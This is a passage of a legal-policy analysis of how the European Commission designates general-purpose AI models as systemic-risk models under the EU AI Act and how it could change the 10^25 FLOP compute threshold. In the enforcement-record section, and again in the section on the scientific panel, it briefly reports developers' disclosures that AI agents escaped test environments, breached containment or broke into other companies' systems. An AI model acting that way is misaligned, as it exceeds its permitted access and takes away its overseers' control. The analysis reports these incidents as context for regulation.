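Formal access is much broader. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for a model's parameters, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the tests. These powers would address the main causes of under-elicitation, such as safeguards that hide an ability and limits on how long a model can reason.

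The Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of the panel, to run an evaluation. It has to consider the experts' contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and the provider can object to the experts. These rules could be awkward to apply in a small field where evaluation companies often work for the developers whose models they test. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments.

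### The decision and the right to be heard

The Commission assesses the evidence against the criteria in Annex XIII and may then designate the model. Article 52 does not require the board's consent or an alert, and it sets no deadline.

The article also contains no equivalent of the rebuttal available above the threshold. The provider still has a right to be heard before a decision that harms it, under Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 88 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, also requires the Commission to take account of procedural guarantees when it enforces Chapter V. But the detailed rules of July 2026 cover only evaluations and fines. A provider facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages, and can ask for access to the file.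 No rule sets comparable terms for designation, but the Commission would be wise to offer them, since a decision taken without a proper hearing is easy to challenge.

A full procedure could take about five months, even without delays. Suppose the AI Office needs two weeks to process the panel's request for information and the provider has four weeks to answer it. The panel then takes two weeks to vote, and the AI Office takes two weeks to handle the alert. Testers take eight weeks to evaluate the model, and the Commission takes four weeks to hear the provider and decide. The total is 22 weeks. Only the AI Office's two periods come from the regulation, and the others are assumptions. A designation based on public evidence about an open-weight model could be much quicker.

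### The public list and reassessment

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list should cover every such model, not just designated ones. Companies could use it to check whether a model they build on has an open-source exemption or is subject to the safety duties. It would also help the Commission, because providers below the threshold could see which models it considers systemic-risk, and both sides could use the same examples when arguing about equivalence.

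The provider of a designated model can ask the Commission to reassess it, at the earliest six months after the designation decision. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since that decision. The Commission must take the request into account but does not have to reassess the model. If it does reassess the model and maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 sets no waiting period after a refusal to reassess, so a provider with further new reasons could apparently make another request immediately.

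The requirement that the reasons be new rules out some good arguments. If the Commission's testers used a faulty benchmark, the provider has to raise that in court, because the fault already existed when the Commission decided. Progress that other models make after the designation does count as new. On the frontier reading, which compares a model with the best ones of the day, that progress could be enough to end a designation. The five-month procedure above and the six-month wait add up to eleven months. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every seven months, they can by then handle tasks about three times as long as when the panel first became suspicious, or nearly seven times as long if it doubles every four months. Unless the provider had improved its model, a designation based on capability would be hard to defend at the first reassessment.

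The threshold reading compares the model with any model above 10^25 FLOP, so progress at the frontier does not affect the designation. A designation based on reach is also more durable, because it depends mainly on the number of users.

### Challenging a designation in court

Because a designation is a decision addressed to the provider, the provider can ask the General Court of the EU to annul it under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It normally has two months to do so. It must therefore decide whether to sue before it can request a reassessment, which it can do only after six months. The duties continue during the case unless the court suspends them.

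EU judges usually give the Commission some latitude in complex technical assessments. They check that the facts are accurate, that the Commission considered the relevant evidence and that the evidence can support its conclusion, but they do not choose benchmarks themselves. A provider would probably lose if it argued only that it preferred a different set of tests. It would have a much better chance if it showed that the Commission had tested its model with better tools than it used for the comparison models.

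The judges do, however, decide questions of law independently. The provider could argue that equivalence must be measured against the current frontier, that reach alone does not justify designation, or that the model is not general-purpose. It could also argue that the Commission misused its compliance powers to collect evidence for a designation. The developer of a mediocre model with many users therefore has more to gain from going to court than the developer of a model that nearly matches the frontier.

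### Proportionality

EU law requires the Commission's measures to be suitable for their aim and no more burdensome than necessary. Since designation is optional, the Commission can consider whether a lighter measure would work, such as asking the provider to follow the safety chapter of the Code of Practice voluntarily. This is a reasonable first step with a cooperative company, but it creates no duty the Commission can enforce if the company changes its mind.

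Some alternatives to designation are harsher. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can request mitigation measures if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate, and the wording does not limit this power to systemic-risk models. In theory, the Commission could therefore ask a provider to withdraw a sub-threshold model without designating it. But it would have to explain why a duty to assess and reduce the risk would not have been enough, which would be difficult except in an emergency.

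Even in an emergency, the Commission may be unable to order interim measures against a model below the threshold. Under the 2026 regulation, it can temporarily keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, but only on a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act. A provider that has met the modest duties that apply below the threshold has not infringed it. Designation would add safety duties, which the provider could later infringe.

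### What designation can achieve once weights are public

A provider can take an open-weight model off its own website and ask hosting platforms to remove it, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded or control how they use them. The duty to protect the parameters against theft serves no purpose once the provider has published them.

Designation would still have some effects:

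- The provider would have to evaluate the model and assess its risks, which would tell the authorities and companies that use the model what to prepare for.
- A provider outside the EU would lose its exemption from appointing a representative there, so the Commission would have somebody to deal with.
- It would have to track and report serious incidents, as far as it can learn of them.
- It could still add safeguards to its own API or chatbot, which many people use instead of running the model themselves.
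- It would have to consider the risks of later versions of the same model before it published them, though probably not those of a new model with its own pre-training run.

These benefits mostly concern knowledge and future releases. If the main danger is that criminals already have the parameters, designation comes too late to prevent it. The Commission would have a better proportionality argument if it relied on the duties that can still have an effect.

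Timing is the more serious problem. Above the threshold, a provider can notify the Commission during training, while it can still decide not to publish the parameters. A provider below the threshold gives no such warning, so the Commission will often learn what an open-weight model can do only on the day it is released to everyone. The Commission's power to designate is therefore weakest for open-weight models, which are especially likely to need designation.

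### The record up to late 2026

The Commission's first formal requests for information, in late August 2026, concerned duties that providers already had. The Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, and according to Mondaq, none of them had taken part in informal dialogues with the AI Office. The Commission has not named the companies it asked about safety and security.

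Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead applies the figure of more than 30 to the safety and security questions. It reports that the Commission was reviewing the answers in October and had questioned Chinese companies, among others. Mondaq is more likely to be right about the figure, because it separates the two sets of requests and explains how the AI Office chose the companies for the copyright set. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, an early report on the requests, also distinguishes the safety questions sent to leading developers from a wave of copyright requests.

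The copyright requests may matter beyond copyright for sub-threshold models, because every provider has to publish a training summary, and the requests could therefore reach companies that have never notified the Commission of anything. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, infers from the requests that the AI Office expects companies to have checked whether they meet the criteria for systemic risk. If they keep a record of that check, the Commission can ask for it when it assesses compliance. He also says that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

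In these months, the Commission gave much of its attention to the most advanced models. Several developers had disclosed that AI agents had escaped their test environments or broken into other companies' systems. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, model monitoring, and AI systems that improve themselves.

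The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, describes that meeting but mentions no qualified alert. Mondaq's account of the first enforcement measures mentions no designation. It is unconfirmed whether the Commission has designated a model under Article 52(4) or published the list that Article 52(6) requires.

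## Changing the threshold and the criteria

The number of models the European Commission might need to designate depends largely on the compute threshold. Raising it would leave a larger number of capable models below the threshold, where nobody has to report them, while lowering it would bring more models under the presumption. The Commission can change the threshold and the criteria in Annex XIII without asking the legislature for a new law. In late November 2026, the threshold was still 10^25 FLOP.

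### What the Commission can change by itself

Article 51(3), in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts to amend its thresholds and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators for high-impact capabilities "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The paragraph gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could require a change.

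The word "shall" creates a duty, but "when necessary" leaves the Commission to judge the timing. A member state that considered the threshold outdated could in theory sue the Commission for failing to act, but would probably lose, because EU judges allow the Commission latitude in technical assessments.

The purpose of the power, to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, also limits how the Commission can use it. The Commission could defend a threshold of 10^26 on the ground that leading developers now use far more compute than they did in 2023, but it could hardly defend 10^30, which no model would reach. The paragraph does not mention the cost of compliance, so if the Commission raised the threshold only to spare companies paperwork, opponents could argue that it had misused the power. However, the Commission could usually find a technical reason for the same number.

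The second power, in Article 52(4), lets the Commission amend Annex XIII "by specifying and updating the criteria" there. The Commission could define "business user", say whether point (a) means total or active parameters, or raise the figure of 10,000 business users. It is less certain that it could add a new criterion, such as whether anyone can download the parameters. Updating a list can include adding to it, but the power covers the criteria "set out in that Annex", which suggests the existing ones. A cautious drafter would present the new factor as a detail of an existing criterion, for example by treating downloads as one aspect of reach.

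A delegated act under Article 51(3) can change which models the Act presumes to have high-impact capabilities, while one under Article 52(4) changes what the Commission considers when it designates a model as a systemic-risk model.

EU law confines delegated acts to the non-essential parts of a law, so the Commission could not use one to redefine systemic risk, drop the requirement that a model be general-purpose, or require providers to notify it of models below the threshold. Those changes would require an amendment, proposed by the Commission and adopted by the Parliament and the Council.

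The Act does not schedule a regular review of the threshold. *Article 112*, in the pre-Omnibus version on the European Commission's page, requires yearly reviews of the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices, but not of Article 51 or Annex XIII. A general report on the Act is due by 2 August 2029, with a proposal for amendments if appropriate. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must also assess whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. That assessment would be a natural occasion to ask for a clear right to evaluate models it is considering for designation, although the Commission may propose amendments at any time.

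### How a delegated act takes effect

The European Commission's *Article 97* page sets out the procedure for both powers:

1. The Commission consults experts chosen by each member state.
2. It adopts the act and notifies the Parliament and the Council at the same time.
3. Either institution has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three.
4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. It can do so sooner if both say early that they will not object.

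The Parliament and the Council can block the act but cannot rewrite it. If the Parliament wanted a threshold of 3 × 10^25 and the Commission had chosen 10^26, the Parliament would have to accept 10^26 or block the act and keep 10^25. This encourages compromise before adoption, and the compulsory consultation lets national governments try to influence the threshold early.

An act adopted on 15 January 2027 would normally enter into force in mid-April, or in mid-July if either institution extended the period. This is fast for EU law, but a developer could plan, train and release a model in the meantime.

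Both powers run for five years from 1 August 2024 and renew automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes renewal at least three months before they expire. Either institution can revoke them at any time, but acts already in force, such as one setting a new threshold, would remain valid.

### The review of the threshold since 2025

In spring 2025, the Commission was already under pressure both to raise the threshold, because many models were probably above it, and to lower it, because DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier described both developments in *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons. He said that the threshold should change over time and that the Commission should supplement it with benchmarks. Pinsent Masons thought raising the threshold would suit the Commission's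 wider effort to cut red tape, and considered DeepSeek very likely to be a candidate for designation whether or not the threshold changed.

Companies wanted the increase quickly. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26, ideally before the duties began on 2 August 2025.

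*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that by July, France and Germany were also pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already has such a mechanism, so presumably they wanted one that was easier to use. The Commission planned to brief national governments at a meeting of the AI Board on 18 September 2025. It preferred to keep the threshold separate from its broader simplification of digital law because it could change the threshold by delegated act.

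That preference probably explains why the Digital Omnibus did not change the threshold. The consolidated text marks the Omnibus amendments, and Article 51 has no such mark. The Omnibus did amend Article 97, but only to add powers under other articles. According to the recitals to the final text, these powers include one to limit the Act's requirements where product-safety law already gives equivalent protection (Council of the European Union, 2026).

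In early February 2026, the Commission ranked its work on secondary legislation in an internal note. It put procedural rules for enforcement first and also prioritized a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It moved the criteria for systemic risk down the list, though it was unclear whether it would still act on them that year. The Commission adopted the enforcement rules in July, but no new threshold followed.

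If the Commission raises the compute threshold before it clarifies the criteria for designating models below it, more models will have to be judged by imprecise criteria.

In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the European Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, even though tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months. In May, the Commission's page on model providers' obligations described the threshold as "currently under review".

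The scientific panel advises on classification, so it may still influence the result. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that on 23 November the members discussed evaluations and the main categories of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and could suggest topics for future work. The article doesn't mention the threshold. The panel had spent part of the autumn on questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that breached containment.

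### Which models each reform would add or drop

| Reform | Models it would add to the upper tier | Models it would drop | Legal means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP | None | Llama 3.1 405B and very probably Kimi K3 | Delegated act |
| Lower it to 3 × 10^24 FLOP | DeepSeek-V3, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and MiMo-V2.6-Flash | None | Delegated act |
| Set it at a tenth of the largest known training run | None, if that run exceeds 10^26 FLOP | More each time the largest run grows | Delegated act, though a formula might be open to challenge |
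| Add a benchmark score as a second trigger | High-scoring models below the threshold | None | Delegated act |
| Require reports, but no safety duties, below the threshold | None | None | New legislation |
| Create a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for biological models | The large ESM3 and ESMC 6B | None | New legislation |
| Exempt developers with little revenue | None | Small companies' models, however capable | New legislation |

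The table shows which models would gain or lose the presumption. The Commission could still designate a model that lost it, and a provider could still try to rebut the presumption.

### Raising or lowering the number

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They argue that the current threshold captures too many models, including older ones that probably do not pose systemic risks, and that a higher one would let the authorities concentrate on frontier models.

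At the cited price of training compute, raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would increase the cost of a training run that reaches it from about $7 million to about $70 million. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would need 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. If its developer used between 30 and 48 trillion, as Xiaomi did for its latest models, pre-training took roughly 2 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K3 is very probably in the systemic-risk tier today, but it would be far below the new threshold, as would the other open-weight models that are now close to 10^25 FLOP.

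A lower threshold would bring in efficient models such as DeepSeek-V3, but also many that are merely large. Training a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than DeepSeek-V3 needed. Any threshold low enough to include DeepSeek-V3 would therefore also include that model, even if it were much less capable.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. Erben and colleagues ask whether the aim is to learn what the newest models can do or to cover every model at a given level of capability. The threshold has to rise with the largest training runs if the aim is to learn about the newest models, but fall as training becomes more efficient if it is to cover a fixed level of capability. If efficiency improved threefold a year, after three years the threshold would be less than four times the compute indicator for general-purpose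 models, and the systemic-risk tier would come to include most of those models.

Article 51(3) fits the first purpose better because it ties the thresholds to the state of the art. The definition of high-impact capabilities does too, because it refers to the most advanced models. But a rising threshold can exclude models that are as dangerous as before. If a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP could help someone build a weapon in 2025, it can still do so after more advanced models appear.

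Erben and colleagues answer that people may develop defences, sometimes with the help of newer AI models, that make a once-dangerous capability less dangerous. This is convincing only for some risks. Software companies can repair flaws that a model finds, but a new vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute. Societal adaptation is therefore a reason to look at particular capabilities, but a poor basis for a single number that covers all of them.

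They also point to the authorities' limited resources. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff in July 2026. If 40 models were in the upper tier and each evaluation took four people eight weeks, evaluating them all would take 1,280 person-weeks, nearly four-fifths of what 36 people can do in a year of 45 working weeks. Doing this every year would leave the Commission little capacity for other work.

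Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their own models, so the Commission does not have to evaluate every model itself and can choose which results to check. Similarly, a tax authority with few inspectors does not normally exempt most taxpayers from filing a return. Limited staff are a good reason for the Commission to set priorities within the systemic-risk tier, but a weaker reason to make the tier smaller.

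Raising the threshold to 10^26 would also help only temporarily. If training compute kept growing four- to five-fold a year, the largest runs would grow tenfold in 17 to 20 months, and the Commission would soon face the same complaint about the new threshold.

### A threshold that moves with the frontier

A relative threshold would rise without a new political argument each time. Erben and colleagues suggest setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, or basing it on the general growth of frontier models. They want it to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models and be reviewed twice a year.

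Suppose the largest known run used 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The threshold would be 3 × 10^25, and a model trained with 5 × 10^25 would be above it. If a rival then completed a run of 10^27, the threshold would rise to 10^26 and the first model would lose the presumption, although nothing about it had changed. One company's training run would therefore change its competitors' legal duties. Basing the threshold on the general trend would reduce this effect, because a single run would matter less.

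The word "known" is also difficult to apply, because many leading developers keep their training compute secret. The Commission learns some figures through notifications, but if it based a public threshold on a confidential figure, anyone could work out that figure by multiplying the threshold by ten. It could use outside estimates instead, but companies would then dispute them.

Providers also need to know the threshold before they start training. If it rose during a training run, a developer might have prepared for duties that no longer applied when the run finished. The Commission could set each year's threshold in advance, which would keep most of the benefit of updating it. Twice-yearly changes would be harder to manage by delegated act. If the Parliament or the Council extended the objection period to six months, one new threshold would take effect just as the next review began.

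Even a well-run relative threshold would select the models trained with the most compute, which are not always the most capable. It would keep the upper tier manageable, but could still miss capable models trained with less compute.

### Benchmarks as a trigger

The Commission could also use Article 51(3) to specify a set of tests and presume that any model above a certain score, like any model above the compute threshold, is a systemic-risk model. A model that exceeded the score would meet the condition in Article 51(1)(a), and its provider would have to notify the Commission. This would make designation largely unnecessary for high-scoring models.

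If the Commission used the score proposed by Hobbhahn and colleagues as a second trigger, with GPT-4o as the cut-off, it would add DeepSeek-V3. Llama 3.1 405B scores lower but would remain covered because it is above the compute threshold.

*Key concerns* instead proposes a capability test as an optional alternative to compute. A company could then choose whichever measure kept its model out of the upper tier, so the option could only make that tier smaller. For example, a weak model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would stay out on its benchmark results, and an excellent one trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would stay out on compute.

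According to the submission, companies do not want to rely entirely on benchmarks because benchmarks saturate and need frequent replacement, and there is no standard way to run them. A trigger based on benchmarks would need regular updates, and each update would require its own delegated act unless the first act left the details to the AI Office. The trigger would also apply only after training, so compute would still be needed for early warning.

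The rule for combining test results matters as much as the tests. For modified versions of systemic-risk models, the submission would compare performance with the original across six areas, including autonomy and software engineering, and require only that the modified model do no better in most of them. A company could make a model much better at autonomous work and software engineering, the two areas that matter most for cyberattacks, and still pass by leaving the other four unchanged. A trigger for the upper tier would need to apply when a model has one outstanding result, as well as when its average is high.

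Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper from the think tank CERRE, object to the compute threshold because they want laws to avoid favouring one technical design over another. They also doubt that compute is sufficient, or even necessary, for estimating risk, and ask the AI Office to reconsider the role of compute. The principle of neutrality supports a capability trigger, which would treat two equally capable models alike however their developers trained them. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported the project, although the views are the researchers' own.

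### Reports from providers below the threshold

A lower threshold that triggered only a duty to report would address the main weakness of designation, which is that the Commission has to find the models itself. For example, the safety duties could begin at 10^26 FLOP and the duty to report at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The provider of a model between the two thresholds would have to tell the AI Office that the model exists, how much compute its training used and how it performed on a few standard tests.

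Providers can supply much of this information easily. For notifications above the threshold, Erben and colleagues recommend asking for the duration of training, the number and type of chips, the share of the chips' peak speed that training is expected to reach, and the basic architecture. They recommend an initial notice three to four weeks before training, a fuller one after training, and another once the model is final. Providers of models below the threshold could use the same form, perhaps submitting only the later notices.

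The reports would also let the AI Office look for outliers. Erben and colleagues propose investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, to catch false declarations. The same method would work equally well for finding candidates for designation. If ten models trained with about 5 × 10^24 FLOP solve between 30% and 40% of a set of software tasks and an eleventh solves 65%, the eleventh has a better training method, contaminated data or a wrong compute figure, any of which would be useful for the AI Office to know.

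However, such a duty would need new legislation. Until the law changes, the Commission could invite voluntary reports. Cautious companies might take part, but a developer that hopes to stay unnoticed would not.

### American thresholds, biological models and small developers

US laws and orders have used some of the options that the EU has not. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. No authority can designate a model below the threshold, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not covered, whatever it can do. A state department recommends changes to the definitions, but the legislature has to make them. The EU AI Act can cover more models and is easier to update, if the Commission uses its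 powers.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from them, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. At $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. Later amendments brought the New York law closer to California's. A similar clause would be useful in the EU, where the Commission does not count the compute used to train a teacher model. But it works only if the authorities can tell that one model was distilled from another, and a company that used a rival model's outputs without permission is unlikely to admit it.

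The best-known precedent for biological models is President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The large ESM3 model and ESMC 6B both exceed the lower threshold.

A threshold like this avoids the argument about whether a protein model is general-purpose, because it applies to all models of a given type. The EU would need new legislation to copy it, since a delegated act under Article 51 can cover only general-purpose models. But here too, compute would not distinguish a model that can design dangerous proteins from one trained only on harmless data. The American order dealt with this partly by requiring reports, which burden the developer of a harmless model much less than a full set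 of safety duties would.

Obligations could also depend on the developer's size. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists rules aimed at developers, along with qualitative criteria, as possible responses to the weakening link between compute and capability. A large company can afford evaluations and usually trains several models, so regulating the company avoids having to decide where one model ends and the next begins. If France and Germany mainly want to protect smaller local firms, a revenue exemption would do that more directly than a higher compute threshold, which would also benefit large foreign companies.

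The exemption would be risky to apply to the models designation is meant to catch. A small company with an efficient training method can publish a model that millions of people download, and the company's revenue is a poor measure of the harm the model could do. A revenue test makes more sense for deciding how much documentation a provider must produce than for deciding whether anyone must test a dangerous model.

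### How a higher threshold would change designation

The Commission can currently designate general-purpose models trained with up to 10^25 FLOP. If the threshold rose to 10^26, the Commission would also have to monitor models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, which are the most likely to be close to the frontier without being at it.

Raising the threshold would shift the burden of proof from the provider to the Commission for each model that fell below the new level. For example, a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP might be excellent at finding software flaws and average at everything else. Its provider must currently notify the Commission, and the model remains classified as a systemic-risk model if the evidence is inconclusive. After the change, the provider would not have to notify the Commission, and the model would not be classified as a systemic-risk model if the evidence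 were inconclusive. The Commission would no longer have to supervise models that did not concern it, but it would have much more work to do on the ones that did.

Article 51 has no rule for a model that loses the presumption of high-impact capabilities. Under Article 51(1)(a), the model still belongs in the upper tier if it has those capabilities, but in practice its provider would probably stop complying with the extra duties until the Commission specified benchmarks or designated the model. A well-drafted delegated act would include a transitional period, so that the Commission could decide which of these models to designate before their providers stopped complying.

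The case for 10^26 is therefore stronger if the Commission makes other changes at the same time. It could add a benchmark trigger under the same article, which would keep the strongest models between the two thresholds in the upper tier. Clearer criteria in Annex XIII would help it decide whether to designate the others. Raising the threshold alone would fit the Commission's priorities of February 2026, but it would make the upper tier depend on a designation power that the Commission is not known to have used.

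### Predictability and the incentive to stay below

A developer can calculate compute before training a model. If it plans a run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, it knows that the model will be below the threshold, can tell its investors so, and need not hire a team to assess systemic risks. Benchmarks and designation are more accurate, but the developer learns the result only after it has paid for training.

The same certainty makes a threshold easy to avoid for a company that is already close to it. A company that planned to use 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP could remove 6% of its training data and finish at 9.9 × 10^24. The model would be almost as good, and the company would have none of the extra duties. The argument that evasion makes a model less capable holds for a company that would have to cut its compute by half, but not for this one. Erben and colleagues add that any definition of cumulative compute gives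 developers a reason to choose methods that comply with its wording but not its purpose. However, finishing just below the threshold is not evidence of avoidance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training did so, and nothing suggests that DeepSeek chose that amount of compute to stay under the threshold.

Avoiding the threshold can also make a model less safe. *Key concerns* warns that companies might skip small safety modifications to stay below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's final guidelines reduced the problem for companies that modify someone else's model, since they become providers only after a large change, but it remains for the original developer. If a model took 9.95 × 10^24 FLOP to train, fine-tuning that adds the usual 1% would push it over the threshold, even if its only purpose was to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. The Commission could remove this incentive by excluding safety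 training from the count, but it would then have to check what each round of training was for.

Changing the threshold only changes the amount of compute at which these incentives apply. Designation can weaken them, because a company gains little by stopping at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP if it expects the Commission to designate a strong model anyway. Companies will expect this only if the criteria are clear enough for them to apply to their own models and the Commission has made at least a few decisions that show how it applies them.
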